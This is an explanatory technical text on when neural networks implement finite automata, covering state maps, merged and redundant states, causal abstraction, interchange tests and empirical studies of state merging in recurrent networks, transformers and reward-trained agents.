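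A less obvious example uses the transformation monoid of the minimal automaton. Each string w defines a function that sends every state to the state the automaton reaches from it by reading w. A machine can use these functions as its states. It starts at the identity function, and reading a symbol composes the current function with that symbol's function. The machine therefore tracks where the prefix would lead from every state, although the automaton has only one start state. This lets it process two halves of a string separately and then compose the results.

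For the four-state counter, the functions are "add 0", "add 1", "add 2" and "add 3", so the construction adds no states. For the cups, the functions are all six rearrangements of three positions, and the six-state network in the table above is the machine this construction produces. The number of functions can grow quickly. Straubing and Weil give a five-state automaton with two symbols whose functions are all 120 permutations of its states, and a third symbol raises the number to 5⁵ = 3,125.

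Duplicate states carry information that never affects later output. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a four-state machine that alternates between outputting 0 and 1 and pauses whenever its input is "stay". Two states are enough, and the map sends s0 and s2 to one and s1 and s3 to the other.

A cascade is a chain of small automata in which each one may read the states of those before it. For the count mod 4, the first component can hold the low binary digit, which flips on every 1. The second can hold the high digit, which flips on a 1 only if the low digit was 1. In the cups example, the first component can hold the ball's position and the second can hold the order of B and C. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton is the image of the reachable part of some cascade whose components only permute their states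 or reset to a fixed state. *Yggdrasil* (2026) uses this theorem to construct recurrent networks that track any finite automaton, with one more layer than the cascade has levels. A network built this way may hold a refined automaton by design.

Some refinements of the same automaton cannot be ranked as finer or coarser than each other. The eight-state counter and the machine that stores the count mod 4 with the last symbol both map onto the four-state counter, but neither maps onto the other. The eight-state counter reaches the same state after the prefixes 1 and 10, while the other machine reaches different states. After 1 and 11111, the eight-state counter reaches different states and the other machine reaches the same one. Cifuentes describes how such maps partially order the machines with a given behaviour, where the machines have outputs and their transitions may be random. In general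 this order need not have a unique minimum, but it has one among machines whose present state, input and output determine the next state.

### The state map as a causal abstraction

The definition of causal abstraction that Geiger and colleagues use allows many-to-one maps. The function that translates the low-level values of a network site into the values of a high-level variable must be surjective, meaning that every high-level value occurs. It may be partial, leaving some low-level values untranslated. The state map φ is surjective by the second step of the proof and partial because it covers only states that some prefix reaches.

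Geiger and colleagues break every alignment into three operations. Marginalization removes variables, variable merge joins several variables into one, and value merge replaces several values of a variable with one. In the 45-degree network, variable merge joins the coordinates x and y into one state variable at each step, and value merge then maps both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to q0.

Their example applies all three operations to a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for x₂ − x₁, and a third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the total of the three units. Marginalization removes the third unit and feeds x₁ and x₂ directly to the output. Variable merge joins the first two units, and value merge keeps only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting model compares the two numbers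 and outputs the larger one.

Merging values can also make a causal explanation more accurate. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, the eight-state counter accepts after four 1s because the count is divisible by 4. Being in r4 instead of r0 makes no difference to whether it accepts.

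Both Cifuentes and Geiger and colleagues point out that abstractions can be composed. If a network maps onto the eight-state counter, it also maps onto the four-state counter, because that first map can be followed by one from the eight-state counter to the four-state counter. This matters for real networks, whose vectors rarely repeat exactly. One map can send all the vectors in a small cluster to r4, and a second can send r4 to q0. The converse is false, since the quarter-turn network maps onto the four-state counter but not onto the eight-state one.

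*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies several definitions of causal abstraction under one equation, which requires translating and running to give the same result in either order. It also defines a stronger kind of abstraction, in which the equation holds for each mechanism separately. The third step of the proof establishes such an equation for a single state update, on every state the network visits.

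Merging values does not always produce an abstraction. In a counterexample from Geiger and colleagues, X can be 0 or 1 and defaults to 0, and Y = X + 2. If the alignment replaces both values of X with "True" but leaves Y unchanged, the merged model can no longer determine Y. Both 2 and 3 are consistent with "True", although the original model gives only 2 by default.

The eight-state counter can fail in the same way, even when the merge joins only equivalent states. Suppose that a researcher merges r0 with r4 and leaves the other six states alone. No suffix separates r0 from r4, so the merge removes nothing that the language needs. But a 1 leads from r0 to r1 and from r4 to r5, and these are still separate, so the merged state has two possible successors. The resulting seven-state machine is nondeterministic. To obtain an abstraction, the researcher must also merge r1 with r5, r2 with r6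 and r3 with r7. The state map does all of this at once, because equivalent prefixes remain equivalent after any further symbol. (Merges that join states which a suffix does separate, as in the parity machine, fail for a different reason.)

### Why the map covers only visited states

A network's correctness on strings constrains only the states that strings can reach. In the quarter-turn network, these are four points on a circle, but the network's functions g and f also apply to every other point of the plane. Starting from (0, 0), the network rejects every suffix. Every state of the four-state counter accepts some suffix, so φ can't map (0, 0) to any of them and preserve the verdicts. If the definition required φ to map all vectors, this network would fail to implement the counter even though it matches the counter on every input.

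The theorems make the same restriction. Straubing and Weil define their map only on accessible states. *Automata Minimization* describes the minimal automaton as a quotient of a sub-automaton, where the sub-automaton leaves out the states that no string reaches and the quotient merges equivalent states. The convention varies in causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps for flexibility, and they note that earlier work by Beckers and Halpern required the map to cover all low-level values.

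Swapping the whole state keeps the network inside the map's domain, because the network reached the inserted state on the source string. A partial swap can put the network outside that domain. In one test, replacing only the x coordinate put the quarter-turn network at (0, 0), where the map is not defined.

### Redundant states in trained networks

The theorem allows a correct network to have redundant states, but it does not establish whether training produces them. Early measurements appear in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, where William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis trained simple recurrent networks on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark from 1982. For each network, they built a prefix tree from a sample of strings and labelled its states with the network's accept or reject outputs. They merged two states if both had the same label and their vectors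 pointed in nearly the same direction, then minimized the resulting automaton.

Of the last two stages, minimization never changes the language, but merging by similarity can change whether the automaton accepts a string outside the sample, and it can leave a nondeterministic machine. For the language of repeated ab, a strict similarity threshold produced a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimization reduced to two. The state counts here exclude the dead state that a string enters once it breaks the pattern. A very loose threshold merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With 300 strings in the tree, the smallest minimized automata had between one and four states, the correct number for every language. Extraction accuracy was 100% for the first six languages and averaged 99.62% for the seventh.

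Merrill and Tsilivis also tracked the state counts during training. The networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the data, but training continued for about twenty more. During those later passes, the number of states before minimization tended to fall for the first six languages, with some sharp upward spikes. The networks' internal machines were apparently becoming coarser even though their answers on the development set had stopped changing. The counts depend on the similarity threshold, so the trend is more reliable than any particular count. Merrill and Tsilivis call this trend implicit merging and only speculate about its cause.

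van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, examined the process in more detail and proposed a mechanism. Their task was parity: output 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 units, small initial weights and no regularization. They trained it on all sequences of up to ten symbols for 1,000 passes. After each pass they extracted an automaton by taking the vector after every training sequence as a state and treating two vectors as one state if they lay closer together than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation.

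At first the automaton had few states, because the small weights kept all the vectors close together, and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each sequence, and the network fitted the training data much like a lookup table. Around when the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. The error on longer sequences then fell suddenly at all lengths at once. The network remained accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in its training data.

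By the end, 103,460 pairs of sequences had merged, and the two sequences in every pair agreed on all future outputs. If merging had been indiscriminate, about half of the merged pairs would have disagreed, because about half of all pairs differ in parity. For a network that is right on every string, the first step of the proof guarantees that two sequences agree on all future outputs when their vectors are exactly equal. In the experiment, sequences whose vectors were merely close also agreed.

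Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose that two sequences require the same outputs from now on and that the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other's vector towards the first then improves its outputs too, because nearby vectors give similar outputs. They model two such vectors as free to move under gradient descent, and find that the squared distance between them settles at

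d² = ½A + √(¼A² + B²).

Here B² is proportional to the average squared difference between the outputs that the two sequences require after the same continuation. B is zero exactly when the two sequences require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, which is the Myhill–Nerode equivalence restricted to that data. In that case, the distance between their vectors shrinks to zero whenever A is negative. Otherwise, the vectors stay apart. A is negative when the initial weights are small enough, the data contains enough continuations, and both sequences are long enough.

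The length requirement predicts redundant states, because pairs that include a short sequence fail to merge even when they are equivalent. As predicted, the network merged two sequences only when both exceeded a certain length. Even above that length, some equivalent pairs stayed separate, possibly because their vectors never came close enough during training. The final automaton had far more than the two states that parity requires. Van Rossem and Saxe used Hopcroft's algorithm to reduce it to the two-state parity machine, which is the minimal automaton for this task.

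With too little data or larger initial weights, the network kept the complete tree and performed at chance on sequences of 100 symbols. Past a sharp boundary in these training conditions, its accuracy jumped to 100%. The theorem applies only past that boundary, because a network that fits just its training data need not have a state map. A finite learned automaton can still be wrong on some sequences even if the training data contains all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that this condition is enough, but the number of learned states matters as well. For example, a machine with 22 states can track parity for ten symbols and then output 0 forever. The tests on very long sequences are therefore better evidence of full correctness than the training set is.

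The same pattern appeared with a different activation function and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and counted the distinct states in its attention matrix and hidden layer. The attention-matrix count rose and then fell, as in the recurrent network, but the hidden layer showed no clear merging. When they used modular addition instead, the hidden-layer count kept increasing throughout training. These counts are fragile, because a noticeably higher or lower distance threshold gave either a single state or the maximum possible number at every stage. They are also hard to compare with the recurrent results, because a transformer has no single vector that it updates with each symbol, and its complete state includes a cache of results from earlier positions.

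## Why a network with coarser states cannot implement the minimal automaton

A state map assigns each network state to exactly one automaton state, though several network states can map to the same one. If two prefixes from different Myhill–Nerode classes leave a network in the same complete state, the network has no state map onto the minimal automaton, and it misclassifies at least one string.

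### Two prefixes in one state

Let u and v be prefixes from different classes, and suppose that h(u) = h(v).

1. No state map exists. A function returns one value for one input, so φ(h(u)) = φ(h(v)) for every function φ. A state map would have to return [u] for one prefix and [v] for the other, and these are different states. It makes no difference whether φ is linear, a deep network or a lookup table.
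2. The network makes a mistake. Some suffix w separates u from v, so exactly one of uw and vw is in the language. Because the network is deterministic, h(uw) = h(vw), and both strings get the same verdict. One of the two verdicts is wrong.

A network that turns its vector by 180 degrees on every 1 has only the two states of the parity machine. The vector is (1, 0) after both ε and 11, so φ would have to map (1, 0) to both q0 and q2. Changing the output function f does not help, because f receives the same vector in both cases.

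A network can have more states than the minimal automaton and still merge prefixes that the automaton keeps apart. For example, a six-state counter records the number of 1s mod 6, so it reaches the same state after zero 1s and after six, although only 0 is divisible by 4. A counter with m states has a state map onto the four-state counter only if m is a multiple of 4.

A network's states can also preserve a distinction that its output function doesn't use. Suppose the 45-degree network accepts whenever its vector lies on either axis, which happens after every even number of 1s. Doubling the angle still recovers the count mod 4 from every vector, and the recovered count changes correctly with each symbol. But the network accepts 11, which the minimal automaton rejects, so doubling the angle does not preserve acceptance and is not a state map. A new output function would be enough to correct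 the network.

The impossibility also limits a theorem that makes alignment look very easy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a few assumptions, that a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, if the alignment can use any invertible function, however complicated. The function transforms the network's activations, the test swaps part of the transformed vector, and the inverse function turns the result back into activations. A flexible enough function can be chosen so that these activations produce whatever output the algorithm predicts.

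In their experiments, flexible functions reached 100% interchange accuracy even on randomly initialized language models that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to".

One of the assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations. A merge, where h(u) = h(v) for different inputs u and v, violates it. Any function maps the two identical vectors to the same result, so a swap from source u has the same effect on any base as a swap from source v. When the rest of the base string separates u from v, the automaton predicts different outputs for the two swaps, so at least one of the trials must fail. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialized transformers satisfy the assumption with probability 1 if they compute with exact real numbers. The merged pairs in van Rossem and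 Saxe's parity experiment show that trained recurrent networks can violate it, at least approximately.

### How merging fails on the four-state counter

A merge leaves an automaton's language unchanged if it meets two conditions. The states in each block must agree on acceptance, and each symbol must take all of them into the same block. No merge of a minimal automaton meets both, because the result would be a smaller automaton for the same language. Four merges of the four-state counter show how they fail:

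| States merged | Do the states in each block agree on acceptance? | Is the next block determined? |
|---|---|---|
| q0 with q2, and q1 with q3 | no: q0 accepts and q2 rejects | yes |
| q1 with q3 only | yes | no: a 1 leads from q1 to q2 and from q3 to q0 |
| q1 with q2 only | yes | no: a 1 leads from q1 into the merged block and from q2 to q3 |
| q0 with q2 only | no: q0 accepts and q2 rejects | no: a 1 leads from q0 to q1 and from q2 to q3 |

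The merge in the first row produces the parity machine. Its transitions are consistent, and it tracks the parity of the count without error. It fails because the block {q0, q2} contains both an accepting state and a rejecting state, which the empty suffix is enough to distinguish.

Merging only q1 with q3 creates no conflict over acceptance, since both states reject, but the merged state then has two possible successors on a 1, q0 and q2. If treated as a nondeterministic automaton, the three-state result accepts every string with an even number of 1s. A deterministic network can have only one successor. If that successor is q0, the network wrongly accepts 11, and if it is q2, the network wrongly rejects 1111.

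A deterministic network cannot merge q1 with q3 without also merging q2 with q0. If 1 and 111 lead to the same complete state, then so do 11 and 1111, which belong to q2 and q0. The smallest merge that joins q1 with q3 and keeps the transitions consistent therefore produces the parity machine. A test that checks verdicts only at the point where q1 and q3 merge would miss the error, which first appears after another 1.

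Training a network to predict the next legal symbol can lead it to merge states that have the same label but different transitions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a marker that moves along a line of five positions, with tokens for left, right and stay. Left is illegal at position 1 and right is illegal at position 5, so positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves. Merging these three keeps the list of legal moves correct. But a step to the right leads from 4 to 5, where another step right is illegal, and from 2 to 3, where it is legal, so the merged state does not determine which moves are legal next.

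To find out which states networks treat alike, Vafa and colleagues trained five architectures to predict the next token. They then fine-tuned each network on 100 small datasets that labeled every position 0 or 1 at random. If a network treats two positions as the same, it tends to predict the same label for both across the datasets. The score below measures how well the fine-tuned networks separate different states. It is 0 if they always give both states the same label and 1 if their labels agree no more often than chance.

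| Network | Line: same legal moves | Line: different legal moves | Othello: same legal moves | Othello: different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba (a state-space model) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

In both the line task and the board game Othello, every network separated states less well when those states allowed the same moves. None of the scores is near 0, so the networks tended to group these states but did not merge them outright. On the line, part of the difference could come from distance, because the interior positions are on average closer to each other than to the ends. The scores describe how the networks generalize after fine-tuning, which is only indirect evidence about their states. The networks'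 ordinary accuracy is even weaker evidence. Their top prediction on the line was always legal, but a network that had merged all five positions could achieve the same by always predicting "stay", which is legal everywhere.

### How much a merge costs

Suppose a network has merged two states of the minimal automaton, s and t, so that every prefix leading to either one puts the network in the same complete state. A test of whole-state swaps draws each source prefix at random, and the prefix leads to s with probability p and to t with probability q. The test draws the remaining suffix independently, and this suffix separates s from t with probability d.

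Consider one suffix that separates them. After a swap, the network gives the same output whether the source state was s or t, but the automaton predicts "accept" for one and "reject" for the other. The network therefore fails either every trial with source state s or every trial with source state t, which is at least a share min(p, q) of all trials with this suffix. Separating suffixes have total probability d, so

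failure rate ≥ d · min(p, q).

If the network has merged several disjoint pairs of states, the bounds for those pairs can be summed. The source and suffix must be drawn independently, because otherwise a test could pair each source only with suffixes on which the network is right. Each failure is also an ordinary classification error on the string formed by the source prefix followed by the suffix.

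Suppose the parity machine's four source states are equally likely, and the number of 1s in the suffix is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 mod 4. A suffix separates q0 from q2 if that number is 0 or 2 mod 4, and q1 from q3 if it is 1 or 3 mod 4. For both pairs, d is ½ and min(p, q) is ¼, so each pair contributes at least ⅛ to the failure rate. The total failure rate is at least ¼, so interchange accuracy is at most 75%.

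A machine that always answers "reject" reaches the same 75%, because only 4 of the 16 combinations of source state and remainder should be accepted. A parity machine that accepts all even counts does no better on this test. It gets those 4 combinations right but wrongly accepts 4 others, so it also scores 75%.

A low score is evidence of merged states only if the tested site contains the complete state. The correct quarter-turn network also scored lower when a test replaced only one of its coordinates.

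The bound can also be very small. If p and q are both 0.05 and d is 0.02, it guarantees a failure rate of only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. A network that fails at exactly this rate scores 99.9%. A test with 1,000 random trials then has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 3,000 trials. Even then, a single failure looks like a stray error. If the test instead used only these two source states, equally often, and only suffixes that separate them, the network would fail at least half of the trials.

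The structure of some tasks makes d small. In the Connect-4 variant with 1,000 rows that Vafa and colleagues described in 2024, if every column holds fewer than 10 disks, all columns stay open for at least 990 more moves. No suffix of up to 990 moves separates two such boards, so a test limited to those suffixes would never reveal that a model had merged them.

In their taxi experiment, they took pairs of different states and measured the share of minimal separating suffixes that a transformer correctly allowed from one state and not from the other. A transformer trained on shortest routes scored only 20%, although nearly all its next turns were valid and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. When each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced with the valid turn the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. A transformer trained on random walks scored 100%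 on the separating suffixes and still produced valid routes with the same rate of detours. A model that fails to separate states can therefore do well on familiar routes and badly on others. The measure uses only outputs, so it does not establish that any internal states coincided.

### Too coarse for one automaton, sufficient for another

If a network merges two prefixes into one state, no function of that state can map them to different states of a reference automaton, whichever automaton is chosen. The merge implies that the network makes an error only if some suffix separates the two prefixes.

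The quarter-turn network's vector is (1, 0) after both ε and 1111, but the eight-state counter is in r0 after ε and in r4 after 1111. No function of the vector can return both states, so the network is too coarse to have a state map onto the eight-state counter. It still classifies every string correctly, because no suffix separates r0 from r4. In the bound, d and the guaranteed loss are both 0.

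A researcher who finds that a network lacks a distinction therefore has to check whether the task requires it before calling the network defective.

### Merged states in recurrent networks

*Representing Formal Languages* reported in 2019 that recurrent networks commonly merge states of the minimal automaton. Joshua Michalenko and colleagues generated about 500 regular languages from random regular expressions, with minimal automata of up to 14 states. They trained a network on 1,000 strings for each language, half of them in the language. They then ran each network and its minimal automaton on the same strings and trained decoders to predict the automaton's state from the network's vector.

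Decoding accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders, including multi-layer networks, did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks followed a machine with fewer states, so they searched for one with a greedy algorithm. At each step, it merged whichever pair of states gave the highest decoding accuracy, until two states were left. Merging states makes decoding easier whatever the network does, and with a single state every decoder would be perfect, so they compared the algorithm with random merges. The algorithm achieved higher accuracy, and it needed relatively few merges to reach 90%.

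The chosen merges often had a simple interpretation. In a language of simple e-mail addresses, the algorithm first joined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it tended to join states at the same position in the string, even though such states can differ in what may follow. For example, the second digit of a two-digit month can be anything from 1 to 9 after a 0, but only 0, 1 or 2 after a 1.

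If the networks had really merged these states, they would misclassify some strings, because some suffix separates any two states of a minimal automaton. Such errors are possible because the networks only had to reach a threshold accuracy, and the training data makes them plausible. Michalenko and colleagues produced the rejected strings by swapping or shuffling characters in accepted strings, which changes only the characters' order. If every string in a language contains exactly one @, every rejected training string would too. The training data would therefore include no rejected string ending in a suffix that separates two states by adding a second @.

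Van Rossem and Saxe's later theory predicts merging under these conditions, because two sequences stay separate only if continuations in the training data distinguish them. A sample of 1,000 strings from a larger automaton covers a much smaller share of the possible continuations than the full set of short sequences in their parity experiment does.

Another possibility is that the network states were distinct and the decoders failed to separate them. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Michalenko and colleagues also trained a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it should have needed, and it never reached zero error even on its training data. Such a decoder could in principle memorize any set of distinct vectors, so some vectors with different labels may have been equal or nearly equal. But training may have stopped short of the best solution. Sutter and colleagues had a similar problem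 when they tested whether a network stores the first of four objects. Their most flexible alignment functions stayed near 50% interchange accuracy, although further experiments suggested that the activations contained the object's identity. They attribute the low accuracy to the functions having too little capacity.

Michalenko and colleagues decoded states but did not intervene on them, so their results cannot settle which explanation is right. One check is to take a prefix for each of two apparently merged states, append the same suffix to both, chosen so that only one of the resulting strings should be accepted, and run the network on them. If both verdicts are correct, the network's complete states must differ, and the decoder missed the difference. If the verdicts are the same, one is wrong, and the network has either lost the distinction or failed to use it. The 2019 results are consistent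 with networks losing distinctions that their data rarely tested, but the decoders may also have missed distinctions that the networks kept.

### Agents that fail to learn the state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, July 2026) examines networks that learn from reward instead of labelled strings. An agent tries to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. At each step, the agent picks the next symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and its only reward is 1 if the automaton accepts at the end. The symbols determine the state, so the agent could in principle work it out.

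The main experiment used a GRU with 128 units and 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states. After training, Allchin fitted a linear probe that predicts the automaton's state from the network's activations. A network failed if its probe, averaged over five training runs, achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The same architecture learned to output the state almost perfectly when trained on the correct answers, so failures were not due to a lack of capacity.

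Of these automata, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same state. In the four-state counter, for example, the four possible starting states lead to four different end states after any string, so the effect of an early symbol never disappears.

| Type of automaton | Number | State probe failed | State recovered, weak reward | State recovered, good reward |
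|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In the table, "good" means at least 85% of the best achievable reward. Across the 106 automata with failed probes, the median reward was 48% of the optimum, and only two reached 85%. The proof for recognizers suggests a similar result, because an agent that has lost track of the state cannot reliably tell which symbol leads to acceptance. But control can require fewer distinct states than recognition, because an agent can merge states that call for the same actions.

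The reference automaton could also have caused some of the failures. Allchin did not minimize the random automata, and 10 of them contain reachable states that no suffix separates. A network could correctly merge such states and still score poorly on a probe that treats them as distinct. To check this, Allchin merged all states that had the same best achievable reward and the same best actions for every number of remaining steps. This changed 28 automata but none of the 153 results.

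A nonlinear probe also failed on 103 of the same 106 automata. When Allchin varied the required improvement from 30% to 70%, the share of permutation automata that failed ranged from 75% to 87%. These results make it less likely that the linear probe simply missed the states, but a failed probe does not prove that two complete states coincide.

Allchin suggests the difficulty lies in how reward reaches early decisions. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely. Unless the agent has already learned to respond to that symbol, the final reward carries no information about the earlier choice. For automata that track the remainder of a binary number, the influence of the earlier state roughly halves with each random symbol. The calculation assumes that the agent's later choices do not depend on the symbols it sees, which may hold early in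 training but not for an agent that has learned to react. Allchin therefore presents this account as a candidate explanation.

Some agents performed badly even though a probe could decode the state. For strings ending in 1000, the probe recovered the state well, but the agent earned only 41% of the optimal reward. On a similar task, with strings ending in 101, Allchin changed the activations along the direction the probe associated with the state. Depending on the training run, the agent's preferred action changed as the automaton predicted in 4% to 47% of cases. Changes of the same size in a random direction had this effect in 4% to 7% of cases. In two of the five runs, the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one, so there was no evidence that those agents used the state the probe had found.

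## Which equivalent automata an interchange test can tell apart

Replacing a network's complete state has the same effect as running the network on a different string. A test that swaps only complete states and checks only outputs therefore gives the same result for every automaton that recognizes the language. To tell these automata apart, a researcher has to replace only part of the state or observe more than the outputs.

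### Whole-state swaps and spliced strings

After a whole-state swap with source prefix v and base suffix w, a deterministic network ends in h(vw), the same state it reaches by reading the spliced string vw from the start. For example, with the base 101 + 11 and the source prefix 111, the spliced string is 11111. It contains five 1s, so a correct network rejects it with or without an intervention.

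The same reasoning applies to the reference automaton, whose prediction is its ordinary verdict on vw. So for whole-state swaps,

interchange accuracy = the share of spliced strings on which the network and the automaton agree.

A perfect score against the minimal automaton means the network classifies the spliced strings correctly. A researcher could learn as much by giving the network those strings without any swap.

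Equivalent automata agree on every string, so they make the same prediction in every trial. The quarter-turn network scores 100% against both the four-state counter and the eight-state counter, although it has no state map onto the eight-state one. A perfect score on whole-state swaps is therefore no evidence that the network has the states of the particular machine tested. The swaps are still useful for checking the site, because if a network is right on the spliced strings but fails the swap trials, the site does not contain the complete state.

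### Sources of further evidence

Success with a small site is more informative. Suppose a recurrent network's state has 128 numbers, and swapping just two of them always produces the right output for the spliced string. Then, on the tested strings, those two numbers carry everything from the prefix that the outputs depend on. Correct behaviour does not guarantee this, because the network could have spread its count over all 128. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this agreement showing where the larger one represents each variable of the smaller one. But a small site does not distinguish the four-state counter from the eight-state one if the swap still transfers the whole count mod 4, since both machines predict the same outputs.

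Restricting the state map to linear readouts can separate equivalent automata. The eight vectors of the 45-degree network lie on a circle, so a straight line can separate any one from the other seven, and a linear readout can identify all eight states. But a linear readout cannot recover the count mod 4, so under this restriction the network matches the eight-state counter and not the four-state one, although without the restriction it has a state map onto both.

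A researcher can also measure the state after a swap instead of waiting for a verdict. With the base suffix 1, the eight-state counter should be in r1 if the source prefix was ε and in r5 if it was 1111. The 45-degree network's vector points to 45° in the first case and 225° in the second, while the quarter-turn network's vector is (0, 1) in both. Ordinary runs on 1 and 11111 would produce the same vectors as the swaps, so the evidence comes from the measurement rather than the swap.

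### The count mod 4 in two bits

Partial swaps, which replace only some of the variables in a state, can distinguish two machines that differ only in the names of their states. For example, each state of the four-state counter can be written as two bits, a high bit followed by a low bit. Ordinary binary labels the states 00, 01, 10, 11, while Gray code, in which successive counts differ in a single bit, labels them 00, 01, 11, 10. The last three columns of the table show the quarter-turn network, which uses one of these codes.

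| Count mod 4 | Binary | Gray code | Network's vector (x, y) | x + y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 |

When the binary machine reads a 1, it flips its low bit, and it also flips its high bit if the low bit was 1. On the same input, the Gray machine sets its high bit to the old low bit and its low bit to the opposite of the old high bit. The two machines have the same states and transitions as automata, but their variables differ when they are treated as causal models.

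Suppose the base prefix has one 1, the source prefix has two, and the test swaps only the low bit.

- In binary, the base state is 01 and the source state is 10. The low bit becomes 0, which gives 00. The count is 0, so the machine accepts if the string ends there.
- In Gray code, the base state is 01 and the source state is 11. The low bit stays 1, so the count stays at 1 and the machine rejects.

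The next table gives the count after a low-bit swap for every combination, with the binary result first and the Gray result second.

| Base count | Source 0 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

The codes disagree in 8 of the 16 cells. In each of these, two of the four possible remainders for the suffix lead to different verdicts, so 16 of the 64 combinations of base, source and suffix distinguish the machines. A network that uses one code scores 75% against the other if the test covers all 64 combinations equally often, and 0% if the test covers only those 16.

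Finding one bit is not enough to identify the code, because the high bit is the same in binary and Gray code for every count. But the two codes also predict different results when the high bit is swapped. With base count 0 and source count 2, the swap produces 10, which is 2 in binary and 3 in Gray code.

The quarter-turn network uses Gray code if x and y are replaced by x + y and x − y. The table's last two columns give this code, with 1 standing for bit 0 and −1 for bit 1. All four combinations of these values occur, so swapping x − y always produces a vector that the network visits on some string, and the network passes every trial against the Gray machine. The low bit of the binary code separates counts 0 and 2 from counts 1 and 3, but no straight line separates those two groups, so a linear map cannot align the network with the binary machine.

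A nonlinear map can raise the network's score against the binary machine to 100%. One such map is an invertible function of the plane that exchanges the vectors for counts 2 and 3 and leaves the other two where they are. The researcher applies the function, swaps x − y, and applies the inverse. The network has not changed, so the verdict on which machine it implements depends on which maps the researcher allows.

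Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a recoding of the same kind. One circuit decides whether two pairs of objects match by computing whether the objects in the first pair are equal, whether those in the second pair are equal, and whether these two results agree. Another circuit also computes the first result, but its second variable already holds the final answer. Each circuit's variables determine the other's. But to reproduce the effect of changing only the first result in the first circuit, one has to fix one variable in the second circuit and change the rule that computes the other. Geiger and colleagues call such an invertible recoding a translation. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless that class is specified.

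### Partial swaps in a correct refined network

A correct network can fail a partial swap because it stores the same information twice. Suppose part A of a network holds the count mod 8, part B holds the count mod 4, and each updates separately. Only 8 of the 32 combinations occur on strings, one for each state of the eight-state counter. Part B looks like an ideal site for the minimal automaton's state. The table gives interchange accuracy against that automaton, with all combinations of base count mod 4, source count mod 4 and suffix equally frequent.

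| How the network reaches its verdict | Only A swapped | Only B swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads A and ignores B | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| It accepts only if A and B both indicate a multiple of 4 | 81% | 81% | 100% |

In the first row, swapping B has no effect, so it scores 62.5% on this test. A probe would still read the count mod 4 from B without error.

The second row shows a different failure. If the base count is 1 and the source count is 2, swapping B leaves A at 1 and B at 2, a combination that no string produces. After two more 1s, B indicates a multiple of 4 and A does not. The minimal automaton accepts, but the network rejects. This kind of state never occurred in training, so the network's ordinary behaviour gives no reason to expect it to accept. Both networks classify every string correctly, and each has a map from its states onto those of the minimal automaton.

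Whether partial swaps can reveal the extra history in a refined machine depends on how its states are encoded. If the eight-state counter uses three binary bits, the highest bit adds 4 to the count, so swapping it never changes a verdict. In three-bit Gray code, the same swap can turn 001, which means 1, into 101, which means 6. This changes the remainder mod 4 from 1 to 2, so the verdict differs after two more 1s.

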